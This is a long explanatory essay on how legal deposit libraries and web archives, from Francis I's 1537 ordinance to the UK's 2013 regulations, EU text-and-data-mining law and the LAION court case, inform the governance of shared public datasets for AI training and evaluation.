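# What legal deposit libraries and web archiving teach about governing public AI data infrastructure

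## Legal deposit, web archives and shared datasets for AI

Legal deposit laws require publishers to give copies of what they publish to named libraries. The practice began in France in 1537, and many countries now have some version of it. Since the 1990s, national libraries and non-profit organisations have also built web archives, which are dated collections of copied web pages that people can still view after the originals change or vanish. Governments, universities and charities now propose similar collections for artificial intelligence, in which one body would keep a shared dataset for many AI developers or researchers to use. Public AI data infrastructure consists of such datasets and the bodies and rules that maintain them for public benefit. Its designers face problems that librarians have long worked on, such as how to collect from unwilling publishers.

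### Deposit from 1537 to 1710

Francis I of France created legal deposit by an ordinance signed at Montpellier on 28 December 1537. According to Saby (2013), in *Approche historique du dépôt légal en France*, the king wanted to gather in his library all works worth seeing, so that people could consult them if they were later forgotten. He also wanted to watch the press, three years after Protestants had posted an attack on the Catholic mass in several towns and on the door of his own chamber. Saby judges that preservation was the main aim. The ordinance had little effect at first, and the crown had to confirm the duty to deposit many times over the following decades.

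Book deposit in England began as a private agreement. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Historical background*, Sir Thomas Bodley, who had refounded Oxford's university library, persuaded the Stationers' Company in 1610 to let the library claim a copy of everything printed under royal licence. The Company was the guild that controlled the London book trade. Parliament made deposit a legal duty in the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, which required printers to hand over three copies of each new book before selling it, one for the King's Library and one each for Oxford and Cambridge.

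The 1662 Licensing Act was mainly a censorship law. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes how it banned publication without a prior licence and also protected the Stationers' commercial interests. The Act's deposit clause lapsed with the rest of the law in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew it.

The Statute of Anne, the world's first copyright statute, restored legal deposit in 1710 on different terms. It gave authors, or whoever had bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for 14 years, with 14 more if the author was still alive. In return, publishers owed nine copies instead of three. *The Statute of Anne, 1710* (The History of Copyright) lists the recipients as the Royal Library, Oxford, Cambridge, the four Scottish universities, Sion College in London and the Faculty of Advocates in Edinburgh. In *Commentary on the Statute of Anne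 1710*, Deazley (2008) interprets the Act as a trade between authors, booksellers and the reading public, with the encouragement of learning as Parliament's chief concern. Deazley also cites an earlier historian who counted evasion of the deposit clause among the statute's faults.

In its *Guidance on the Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* (2013), the Department for Culture, Media & Sport still traces the British deposit regime to these two statutes. The 2013 regulations extended the duty to e-books, e-journals and websites. France had already extended its own deposit duty to maps in 1648, photographs and sound recordings in 1925 and the internet in 2006. One French statute, since replaced, also covered "expert systems and other artificial intelligence products" sold on a physical medium, in the wording of WIPO's *Law No. 92-546 of June 20, 1992, on Legal Deposit*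 (1992).

Over time the surveillance aim dropped away and completeness became the ideal. UNESCO's *Guidelines for Legal Deposit Legislation* (Larivière, 2000) treats being "as comprehensive as possible" as the main characteristic of the system. The web has made that ideal harder to meet. In *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), a volume from the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL), Minna Karvonen accepts that libraries can save only a fraction of what people publish online. Karvonen suspects that the period when national libraries could keep everything was short and is probably ending.

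### How a web archive is made

A librarian or other curator first picks seeds, the web addresses where a crawler will start. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more, and one run of it is a crawl. The Library of Congress uses Heritrix, a crawler released in 2004 by the Internet Archive, an American non-profit digital library. *Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives* (2019) describes how it works. Heritrix takes the first seed from a queue, fetches the page and saves it in WARC, a container format for archived web content. It then adds every address it finds on the page to the queue and repeats the process with the next address.

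To keep the crawler from following links across the whole web, the curator also sets a crawl policy, which specifies which sites it visits, how deep it goes and how often it returns. A crawl may stay on the seed's own site, include its subdomains or cover a whole national domain. The Library of Congress measures depth in hops, the number of links between the seed and a page, and acknowledges that this limit is arbitrary because hops do not correspond to a site's folder structure.

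WARC files need separate replay software to display a page, as Archive-It's *What is web archiving* explains. At the Library of Congress, a WARC file holds about 100 megabytes, and one site may fill several. Replay software finds a copy by its address and date. In the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public web archive, the address of each copy contains the time of capture. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) gives the example of an old Google home page with 20100205062719 in its archive address, meaning 5 February 2010 at 06:27:19 UTC. The software also rewrites the links inside each page so that pictures and style sheets load from the archive. Without this step, an old page could appear with current pictures.

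Many sites now send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that then requests the text. Heritrix does not make those requests, so the text never reaches the archive, a problem that *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) examines in detail. Crawlers that operate a real browser can capture such pages, but they are much slower, and in 2023 the Internet Archive still ran most of its crawls on Heritrix. Any dataset that a developer extracts from a Heritrix crawl will be missing the same text.

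### robots.txt

A website's owner can ask crawlers to keep out. The usual means is robots.txt, a file in which the site states which crawlers may visit which pages. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, turned it into a formal internet standard in 2022. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
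Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first pair of lines asks CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl, to leave the whole site alone. The second pair asks every other crawler to avoid one folder. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies. If the site has no such file, crawlers may fetch everything, so an owner who does nothing has, under the protocol, allowed all crawling. (A server that breaks down counts the other way, and the crawler must then assume that the whole site is closed.)

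Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise site owners who need to control access to use passwords or similar measures. The evidence on whether crawlers comply is mixed. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which the AI crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the file. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied the rules on their own university's servers and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Both results may well be right, because crawlers that gather training data are different programs from those that fetch pages to answer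 a user's search, and Kim and colleagues had logs from only one institution.

European law has made the file more important. The EU lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out by machine-readable means, and its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. The rule assumes that rightsholders make this choice themselves. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) tested that assumption on 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) of the sites opted out of AI training. Default settings of platforms or hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic, against 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany. Many site owners have probably refused or allowed AI training without knowing it.

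A working group of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, is trying to write a common vocabulary that owners can use to state their preferences about AI use. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's August 2026 draft, still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. The group does not plan any technical enforcement.

### Training data, evaluation data and the case for sharing

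AI developers need two sorts of data, for nearly opposite reasons. Training data is the material from which a model learns. The developer runs it through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the material well. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer prepares a 900-page book of 400,000 words. The developer cuts the book into around 50 chunks and shuffles them, so Chapters 9 and 10 may reach the model before Chapter 1. The developer also breaks the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. More text and more variety are usually better for training.

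Evaluation data is material for testing a finished model, such as a set of questions with known answers. It can be small, but it must not be in the model's training data. Suppose a ministry writes 500 questions about its benefit rules and puts them online with the answers. If a crawler collects that page and a developer trains on it, the next model may score highly by recalling the answers. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score. Evaluators have trouble ruling it out when they cannot find out what the training data contains.

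Developers and evaluators have several reasons to use a common dataset. One is the cost of building their own. Tarkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that Google spent 400 million dollars on scanning about 25 million books, more than almost any university or start-up could afford. A common dataset also makes models easier to compare. The web changes daily, so two teams that crawl the same seeds a month apart collect different pages, and a difference between their models may come from the pages. Teams can rule out this cause by using a reference dataset, which is a shared dataset that is fixed, documented and versioned. Documentation also protects users from legal surprises. Books3, a collection of more than 170,000 books that developers used for training, is believed to have come from a website with no right to distribute all of them, and it later featured in lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft,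 Meta and Bloomberg.

These aims can conflict. If the keeper deletes a work because its author objects, the dataset no longer exactly matches the one on which earlier researchers reported results. Publishing test questions so that everyone can inspect them also lets crawlers collect them.

Current proposals are of four main kinds. National data portals, such as the planned National Data Library in the United Kingdom, would give researchers and developers one route to data that public bodies hold. Library book corpora provide text from scanned books for training AI models. Open web crawls, of which Common Crawl is the best known, copy part of the public web for anyone to download. Shared test sets give different teams the same documents and questions so they can compare their systems.

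### Four questions for any collection

Anyone who builds a collection from other people's work has to determine who authorised the collecting, what copyright basis the copying has, what is missing, and who pays.

Bodley's library collected under a contract with a guild, and the libraries of 1710 under an Act of Parliament. Many crawler operators have neither a contract nor a statute and copy what is publicly reachable. Even a statute may leave public access unsettled, because a right to collect material does not include a right to show it. *Legal deposit*, a list from the International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), covers twenty countries whose libraries archive the web under deposit law. Anyone can consult Iceland's archive online, while Sweden's library may collect but gives no access.

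Collectors can comply with copyright law by using works whose copyright has expired or by buying licences. They can also rely on a text and data mining exception, which lets some users copy works for computer analysis without permission. In the United States, they can rely on fair use, under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Tarkowski and colleagues argue that most books cannot be licensed at any price. Most books still in copyright are out of print, no register lists who owns the rights, and often nobody is actively managing them.

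Every collection also has coverage bias, a systematic difference between what it holds and what it is meant to represent. Bodley could claim only books printed under royal licence. France excludes part of its web from deposit for economic and technical reasons. Objections also create gaps, which are hard to detect from the collection alone. Lawenda drew 10,000 random domains from the Slovak registry and compared them with the Slovak domains that Common Crawl had recorded. The Common Crawl list missed about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that block its crawler never get onto it.

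The 1710 Act put much of the cost of deposit on publishers, who gave away nine copies of each book. In web archiving, the library bears most of the cost because it has to run the crawler and store the files permanently. A legal duty without a budget can go unfulfilled for years. France made the deposit of sound recordings compulsory in 1925, but the national library said it had no room for such a service, and the first recording arrived in January 1940.

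### Where the comparison with libraries may fail

The comparison between deposit libraries and AI datasets is sounder for collecting works than for using them. A library serves readers one at a time, whereas a developer trains a model on the whole collection. Some deposit rules require one-at-a-time access. Under the British regulations of 2013, each library may show a given electronic work on only one terminal at once. A library reader costs a publisher one sale at most, but a model trained on the same collection can produce text for millions of people, and some of that text may compete with the books.

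How far this changes the copyright position is debatable. Tarkowski and colleagues stress that a model is trained on shuffled fragments rather than on books in their original order, which makes training look less like lending out a copy. But someone has to copy the whole book first, and they accept that this step may engage copyright. Shuffling also does not guarantee that the model cannot repeat passages, and they suggest using books to test models for this.

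Gaps are also harder to notice in a model's training data than in a library. A reader who asks for a missing book learns that the library does not have it, but someone who asks a model a question has no catalogue to consult and cannot tell whether a thin answer is due to the subject itself or to missing material. The proportions of a collection also matter more when it is used for training. Ten thousand near-identical shop pages do little harm in an archive, where nobody has to open them, but in training data each one influences the model unless the developer has removed the duplicates.

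Deposit libraries can also accept delays in access more easily than AI developers can. Francis I wanted books kept for a day when people had forgotten them, and a library with that purpose can accept an embargo, a period in which it restricts access to what it has collected. AI developers generally want work while it is recent, when it is worth most to its publisher. They also have more trouble undoing a mistake, because withdrawing a book from a trained model may require training the model again without it, whereas a library can take the book off the shelf.

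## The United Kingdom's deposit law and web archive

Since April 2013, six libraries have had the right to copy British websites without asking the owners. They are the British Library, the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the Bodleian in Oxford, Cambridge University Library and Trinity College Dublin. The libraries copy at least four million sites a year, but under strict limits set by Parliament, an outside researcher can do little more with most of them than read single pages in a reading room.

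### How Parliament authorised the copying

The *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003* requires anyone who publishes a work in the United Kingdom to deliver a copy, at their own expense, to each deposit library entitled to one. If a publisher fails to deliver, the library can ask a court to order delivery or, where that is not appropriate, payment of up to the cost of making good the failure. The Act largely restated older law on print. It had no effect on electronic works at first, because it covers only the kinds that ministers describe in regulations.

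The Act also requires ministers to consult the libraries and the publishers likely to be affected before making those regulations. Ministers must conclude that publishers' costs are not out of proportion to the public benefit, and that the rules do not unreasonably prejudice publishers' interests. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve a draft.

Under Section 7, neither a library nor a reader may use, copy, adapt, lend, transfer or dispose of deposited electronic material unless regulations allow it, and anyone who suffers loss from a breach can sue. Section 8 protects whatever the regulations allow from copyright claims. A Commons committee had a clause to that effect before it on 4 June 2003, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 7* (2003). The two sections make deposited electronic works harder to use than ordinary copyright works, because a researcher who could rely on a copyright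 exception for other works still needs the regulations to permit the use.

Ministers took almost ten years to produce the regulations. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport (DCMS) consulted three times, and the second draft, of 2010-11, failed. It would have required publishers to hand over on request any work that a crawler could not reach because of a paywall or other barrier, possibly including databases. According to DCMS's *Impact assessment for the Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* (2013), the government lacked evidence that publishers could bear this burden. The final version made crawling the normal way to deliver works, and publishers need not deposit a work that a crawler cannot collect.

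DCMS also considered having the libraries ask each owner for permission. It estimated that staff could obtain permission for 700 to 1,200 new websites a year, which would cover about 0.1% of British sites after ten years. The estimate may have been pessimistic, since the department was arguing for a statute. But even ten times as many permissions would have left out more than 90% of the four million sites that the libraries now crawl. Anyone who tried to build an AI dataset by asking website owners one at a time would have the same problem.

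The last consultation, in early 2012, drew 27 responses, including those from all six libraries, four publishing trade bodies and three publishers. DCMS's *Government Response to the Consultation on the Legal Deposit of Non-Print Works* records concessions to both sides. The government gave publishers a month's notice, instead of 14 days, before a crawler could ask for material behind a login, and limited the libraries' own research to non-commercial work. For libraries and researchers, it added criticism, review and news reporting to the purposes for which a reader may have a copy.

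Ministers laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 28 January 2013. By then libraries and publishers' trade bodies had settled most of the text in the Joint Committee on Legal Deposit. The committee's *Non-Print Legal Deposit regulations laid before parliament* (2013) presents the principle and content of the regulations as the joint work of libraries and publishers. Only two members spoke in the Lords committee debate on 6 March (Hansard, 2013). Lord Gardiner of Kimble moved the draft for the government, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said the balance "feels about right". Both Houses approved the draft, and the regulations came into force on 6 April 2013.

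### What the libraries may copy

Under *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013*, a library makes a legal request for an online work by sending a crawler, which the law calls a web harvester. The crawler must use an internet address that the library has set aside for this purpose. The publisher meets its duty to deposit the work when its server automatically returns the page, as it would to any visitor. A publisher can also agree a different method with the library, such as uploading files.

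For pages behind a login, the library must first give the publisher at least a month's written notice. The crawler's request to the login page then counts as a request for everything behind it. A publisher who neither supplies login details nor arranges another method of delivery breaches the Act.

The libraries have a separate right to copy pages directly from the open web. It differs from the right to request only in that it also covers pages published before April 2013. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport expected the two rights to look much the same in practice, since a crawler collects the pages in both cases.

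Regulation 18 treats an online work as "published in the United Kingdom" if it appears on a site whose domain name relates to the country or a place in it, or if the person who makes it available carries out any activity relating to its creation or publication in the country. A blog on a .com address therefore counts if its author writes it in Leeds. Works that only people abroad can open do not count.

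The second test is broad, and a crawler cannot detect where a page was written, so the libraries rely on indirect signs. The British Library's *Legal deposit and web archiving* lists domain endings such as .uk, .scot and .london, a British contact address, other information showing that the content was created in the country, and a server in the United Kingdom. The server is probably the weakest sign, because the regulation concerns the publisher's activities and does not mention servers. For international publishers whose sites mix material from several countries, DCMS expected libraries and publishers to discuss individual works.

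Under the law, the libraries may not collect works that consist only of film or sound, or pages with personal data that only a restricted group can see, such as posts to friends on Facebook. The law does cover public blogs, open social media pages and readers' comments under articles.

### What publishers received in return

Lord Gardiner told the House of Lords that the access rules were meant to mirror those for printed books. A library with one printed copy can lend it to only one reader at a time, and regulation 23 likewise lets each library show a digital work on only one terminal at a time, though the library may have any number of terminals. On the web, a work is normally a single page. *User access*, guidance from the Agency for the Legal Deposit Libraries, treats a news article and its embedded pictures as one work, and a linked file that opens in another tab as a separate work.

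Readers must also be on the library's premises, because the 2003 Act defines a reader as someone physically there for research or study. Ministers therefore could not have allowed remote access by regulation alone. Regulation 24 also requires libraries to wait at least seven days after an online work arrives before letting anyone read it.

Under regulation 25, a copyright owner can request a renewable embargo of up to three years, but must satisfy the library that letting a reader view the work would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. This protects publishers more than the rules for print, where an embargo depends on agreement between publisher and library.

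Regulations 27 and 28 govern copies that readers take away. A reader must sign a declaration that the copy is for a permitted purpose, such as non-commercial research, and must pay at least the cost of making it. A copy for research may contain only a reasonable proportion of the work. Cambridge University Libraries' *Electronic Legal Deposit* sets this limit at one chapter or 5% of a book, whichever is greater, and one article from each issue of a journal. The library must supply the copy on paper unless the rights owner has agreed to another form. Cambridge forbids downloads, emailing, screenshots and photographs of the screen.

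These limits have no end date. Once the copyright in a printed book expires, anyone may copy it, but the limits on a deposited e-book continue. All six libraries and many research bodies objected to this in 2012. Lord Gardiner replied that the problem would not arise for many years, because copyright lasts for 70 years, and promised to look at it again when the government reviewed the regulations. Publishers cannot have a work removed, even one they put online by mistake. The library must keep at least one copy, although it can withhold access.

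### Could a library use the collection for AI work?

Regulation 20 permits a deposit library to use the collection for its "own non-commercial research", on any subject, and for reviewing and maintaining the material. The regulations do not mention AI, so how far this permission covers AI is a matter of interpretation.

On a natural reading, the law allows some AI work. Library staff could train a small model to sort archived pages by topic, which would help maintain the collection. They could also check the dates a language model gives for events against archived news. The definition of a deposit library includes anyone acting on its behalf, so a contractor could probably do the computing. DCMS suggested a similar use in 2012, when it said that searches across the whole archive might show when a new word became established in English.

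It is more doubtful that the law permits building a training dataset. Regulation 20 permits use, but the 2003 Act treats using and copying as separate activities and counts only temporary copies as part of use. Lasting copies have their own rules, which cover preservation, copies for readers and versions for visually impaired people. A developer normally extracts the text from web pages, cleans it and stores the result for months, and a publisher could argue that the stored text is a lasting copy made for none of those purposes. A library that processed pages straight from the archive and kept no separate corpus would have a stronger case.

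The clearest obstacle is the restriction on sharing data. Libraries may lend or transfer online works only among themselves, with a special arrangement for Scotland's Faculty of Advocates, so they cannot give a corpus to a university or a company. The Act's application to trained models is less certain. Its restrictions extend to a copy "at any remove" from the deposited work, and lawyers could dispute whether a model that can repeat passages contains such a copy. A library that trained a model for its own research and kept it in-house would take less risk than one that published it.

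Outside researchers cannot use regulation 20. Since 2014, British copyright law has allowed text and data mining for non-commercial research, but the exception does not override section 7 of the deposit Act. Gooding, Terras and Berube therefore concluded in *Towards User-Centric Evaluation of UK Non-Print Legal Deposit* (2019) that such mining was "largely impossible" with the collection. Library staff reported some queries about it, although several saw no great demand. Demand for large amounts of text has grown a great deal since then, and Norway now pays to train language models on its deposit collection.

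### The yearly crawl and the curated collections

The UK Web Archive, which the six libraries run together, collects in two ways. The first is a yearly crawl that tries to copy every British site it can identify, at least four million sites with several billion files. The crawler stays within each site's own domain, pauses between requests to avoid overloading the site, and stops at a set depth or volume. Large websites are therefore more likely than small ones to be incomplete in the archive.

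Curators add smaller collections that the crawler can revisit more often, sometimes daily or hourly. Subject specialists and other experts nominate the sites. *The UK Web Archive* (Bingham, 2026) describes 2025 collections on the Women's Rugby World Cup, the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War and the bicentenary of the Stockton and Darlington Railway. Earlier collections covered general elections, Brexit and the COVID-19 pandemic. The curators also tested Browsertrix, a crawling service that captures interactive pages and social media posts, which the archive had found very difficult to collect.

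The regulations give site owners no way to opt out. The crawler identifies itself in the server's log, and the British Library tells owners that they may ignore this information and need not change their robots.txt files. DCMS wrote in 2012 that some owners might wish to edit robots.txt to reflect the libraries' "special dispensation for archiving", which implies that a general ban on crawlers does not cancel the duty to deposit. One publisher warned during the consultation that its development and testing costs would rise if the crawler disregarded such files. Collections that honour opt-outs lose sites whenever owners object, as Lawenda found with Common Crawl. The British collection largely avoids that loss, and publishers accepted this under rules that keep the copies in reading rooms.

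The archive has other gaps. DCMS expected the libraries to be collecting only 40% to 55% of eligible e-books, journal issues and similar publications after ten years, because crawlers would meet technical problems that publishers had no duty to fix. According to the Legal Deposit Libraries' *Joint Collecting Framework for Legal Deposit 2023-2030*, the material they cannot yet collect includes some types of social media and publications that are dynamic databases. New digital deposits can also wait a long time for processing.

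Anyone using data from the archive needs to know about such gaps, and the curators have adopted datasheets from machine learning to describe them. A datasheet is a structured record of where a dataset came from, how it was compiled, its known biases and its suitable uses. According to Bingham, the Datasheets for Web Archives Toolkit explains how to write one and gives examples. Researchers can download datasheets for individual collections, such as the 2010 general election collection.

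The datasheets accompany datasets of curated metadata, the descriptions that staff write as they select and catalogue sites. The libraries can publish this metadata because they created it, but the archived pages remain under the access rules. A researcher anywhere can therefore study which sites the curators chose for an election collection, but must usually visit a reading room to read the archived pages.

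### The cyber-attack of October 2023

In October 2023 a cyber-attack on the British Library cut off access to the web archive and to the library's deposited e-books and journals. The six libraries had prepared for a fire or flood rather than a cyber-attack. They kept copies of the material at four sites, in London, Yorkshire, Aberystwyth and Edinburgh, and software continually compared the copies for errors. The British Library recovered the archive's data after the attack, but staff had to rebuild the systems readers used to find and view it from scratch on new infrastructure.

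Recovery took about three years. On 9 April 2026 the British Library announced in *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026) that readers could again view e-books and journals on the computers in its reading rooms in London and Boston Spa. The service covered only material from before October 2023 and excluded deposited maps and the web archive. Printing was not yet available, so readers could not make the paper copies that the regulations allow.

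The web archive returned on 26 October 2026. According to the British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026), it initially held only material up to December 2022, and users could explore it only by typing in a site's full address. Readers could view it at the British Library and the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, with Oxford, Cambridge and Dublin due to follow later in the year.

Collecting had continued in the meantime. Bingham reported in January 2026 that the curators were running crawlers on Amazon's cloud servers, so the 2025 collections exist, although readers cannot yet see them. Researchers who need pages from 2023 or later still have to wait. The shutdown also shows a risk of keeping a shared dataset under one operator, because the rules that protect publishers prevent anyone outside the six libraries from holding a spare copy.

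### Who pays

The regulations provide no funding. Before they took effect, DCMS estimated costs and savings over the first ten years, using figures from the British Library, the Publishers Association and others. The table shows the department's range for online works, in millions of pounds at 2009 prices, with future years discounted.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the libraries | 25.5 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
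| Cost to publishers | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Publishers' savings on print deposit | 11.8 | 14.1 | 16.5 |

On these figures, the libraries pay for the system and publishers gain about £5 million overall. Publishers save money because they can agree to deposit an e-book instead of printed copies. DCMS put the administrative cost of depositing up to six copies of a printed work at £19.74, compared with £3 to £6.50 for one electronic copy that the libraries share.

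The saving is the least reliable number in the table. It is based on an older estimate that print deposit cost publishers £53 million, which DCMS thought too high and cut to a fifth. Publishers who answered the consultation did not expect significant savings overall. The library figures are more detailed, with separate sums for staff, storage and maintenance, but they are forecasts from 2012 that predate the cyber-attack and the rebuilding after it.

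More than 80% of publishers had fewer than ten employees, and DCMS calculated that the regulations would cost these firms only £26 a year on average. The department still exempted them from the more demanding duties until April 2014.

The university libraries pay a yearly fee towards shared infrastructure and staff. Gooding and colleagues found that Oxford and Cambridge had also paid for extra servers, dedicated computers and staff time. Some interviewees there thought it necessary to ask what readers were gaining from this spending.

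### What the review found

The government had promised to review the regulations after five years, and it gave the task to the Joint Committee on Legal Deposit, so the libraries and publishers who had negotiated the rules also assessed them. DCMS's *Post Implementation Review of the Legal Deposit libraries (Non-print Works) Regulations 2013* (2019) had the narrow purpose of judging how far the regulations had allowed non-print works to be preserved for future generations.

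Publishers were broadly content. The News Media Association's *Government Publishes Legal Deposit Regulations Review* says the trade body had worked to ensure the process did not harm publishers' commercial interests, and describes the collecting as still a work in progress. The libraries were less satisfied with access, and their evidence compared use of the deposit archive unfavourably with use of a smaller, open web archive they also run.

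Using access statistics from the British Library, Gooding and colleagues found that an average of 225 people a month consulted the deposit web archive across all six libraries from 2014 to 2017. They also surveyed 80 library users at Oxford and Cambridge, and the large majority said they would not choose to use electronic deposit material regularly. The sample was small and came from two wealthy universities, whose members can often read the same journals through subscriptions. Access rules were only part of the reason for the low use, since many scholars did not know the collection existed or saw no use for old web pages. Library staff, however, mostly blamed the rules.

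According to ALPSP (2019), a publishers' association, the review recommended a public consultation on widening access to the web archive and on aligning the deposit rules with copyright law. It also recommended extending the provisions for visually impaired readers to everyone with a disability. In their framework for 2023 to 2030, the Legal Deposit Libraries were still planning to follow up on these proposals. They also wrote that users said the limits on remote access and data analysis were harming research and leading people to use collections held abroad. When the web archive reopened in October 2026, readers still had to visit a library to see most of it.

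## Deposit and text-mining law in other countries

Many European countries combine broad collecting with narrow access, as the United Kingdom does, but a few are more open. Of the six European Union members in the table, five have a deposit law that covers the web, and the Netherlands relies on voluntary arrangements. "EU minimum" means that libraries and research bodies may copy works they can lawfully access and analyse them by computer for scientific research.

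| Country | Deposit law covers the web since | Who collects | Who may read | Computer analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 1997 | National and University Library | Anyone online; on site, one user at a time, if the publisher restricts access | EU minimum |
| Denmark | 2004 | Royal Danish Library | Researchers who apply individually | EU minimum |
| Estonia | 2006, new Act in force 2017 | National Library | Users of authorised computers in deposit libraries; anyone online if the copyright holder agrees | EU minimum; wider research access unsettled |
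| Finland | 2008 | National Library | Visitors to the deposit libraries and two special libraries; public index online | EU minimum |
| France | 2006 | National Library and National Audiovisual Institute | Accredited users on site | EU minimum; library weighing its terms |
| Netherlands | No such law | National Library and others | Visitors on site | EU minimum |

In Croatia, deposited works are open unless the publisher restricts them, whereas in Britain readers must go to a library to read them. Serbia lets publishers choose between open access, access in the library and a "dark archive" that nobody can read. According to CENL, around 70% choose library access and 15% to 20% choose open access. These figures are for PDF copies of printed publications, mostly periodicals, so they may not apply to websites, which are usually free to read already. They do suggest that a collection will stay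 mostly closed if works are opened only when publishers agree.

In Finland, people can look up from home which web addresses the library has collected and on what dates, but they cannot read the archived pages there. IIPC notes that the full-text index is available only on the premises. Researchers can still use the public index to detect coverage bias, because they can check whether a group of sites is missing without seeing any protected text.

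Estonia collects higher-quality deposits than most countries. Since 2017, publishers have had to deposit the output-ready files of printed books, so the library receives clean text without scanning pages. The library must also make deposited works accessible for research as an Estonian language corpus, but Kristel Veimann of the National Library writes in CENL's volume that the library still has to find a way to open a "quite closed" collection to researchers. Veimann also reports an early guess that AI produced 12% of the Estonian book market in 2023, which matters to anyone who wants a corpus of human writing.

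The French national library had collected more than 50 billion web addresses, or 2.3 petabytes of data, by 2025. A 2021 law extended deposit to all born-digital works, including e-books, but the ministry was still drafting the decree needed to apply it when CENL's volume appeared. The library wants to supply data to universities and industry. Its president, Gilles Pécout, sees two lawful ways to do this. The library could confine analysis to its own premises and servers, or the state could create a new scheme to pay authors and producers.

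The Dutch national library has no statutory right to collect. Publishers have deposited books by agreement since 1974, and the library has archived selected websites since 2007, giving owners the chance to object. It avoids the long wait for regulations that British libraries faced, but it has to deal with owners site by site, so it covers only a small part of the Dutch web.

### Articles 3 and 4 of the EU copyright directive

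The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market sets the EU minimum. It defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for mining in scientific research. Libraries, museums and archives count as heritage institutions if the public can use them. Both kinds of institution may keep the copies in secure storage so that others can verify the results. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids such mining has no effect. A research organisation loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

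Article 4, the general rule, lets anyone mine works, including for profit, unless the rightsholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Users may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires.

If a newspaper publishes its articles openly with a machine-readable opt-out from mining, a university could still copy them under Article 3 to study how reporting on migration has changed. A company would need a licence to use them for a commercial model.

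Both articles require lawful access, which limits their use for deposit collections. *Development of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on copyright for research libraries, defines the term broadly to include an institution's own collections, subscriptions, donations and works it holds through exceptions in national law. On that reading, a deposit library has lawful access to its own archive. An outside researcher's position is weaker, because Article 3 permits copying but does not oblige a library to hand over files. For example, a historian who may read French web pages only at a terminal cannot use the directive to demand a copy of them.

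Article 3 also does not settle what a library may do with the results. The same paper concludes that a library could release a trained model for public use, including commercial use, if the model contained no reproductions of the works. Selling or licensing the corpus to a company would fall outside Article 3, and the company would have to respect opt-outs under Article 4. Whether a library could license its corpus to other research organisations is also doubtful, according to the paper. A library could therefore find it easier to share a model than the dataset behind it, although other researchers would need the dataset to check or improve the work.

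### A non-profit dataset builder in court

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links paired with descriptions, but not the images themselves. Developers have used it to train image generators. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took web addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images in the second half of 2021. It used software to compare each image with its description and kept only the addresses and descriptions of pairs that matched well enough.

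One of the images was a stock photo agency's online preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke. The agency's terms barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued for an injunction. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) points out that the case is about copying an image to build a dataset, not about training a model.

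The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION on 27 September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. It did not decide whether Germany's version of Article 4 also protected LAION, but suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret such text.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and went further than the lower court, holding that both exceptions applied (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The judges accepted that the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own, but held that it was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. They assessed this by the technology of 2021, so a similar notice might be effective today. They held that the research exception applied because building the dataset was itself a methodical,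 verifiable step towards later knowledge. Commercial developers could also use the dataset, but this made no difference because no company controlled LAION.

The ruling is encouraging for public bodies that want to build AI datasets, because preparing data can count as research even if the builder does not train a model. It does not show that they may distribute the works. LAION gave out links, so every user needs their own legal basis to download the images again. Links also break and pictures change, so such a dataset is a poor reference dataset. A library that distributed the text of its web archive would avoid these changes but would need a right to share copies, which the Hamburg court did not consider.

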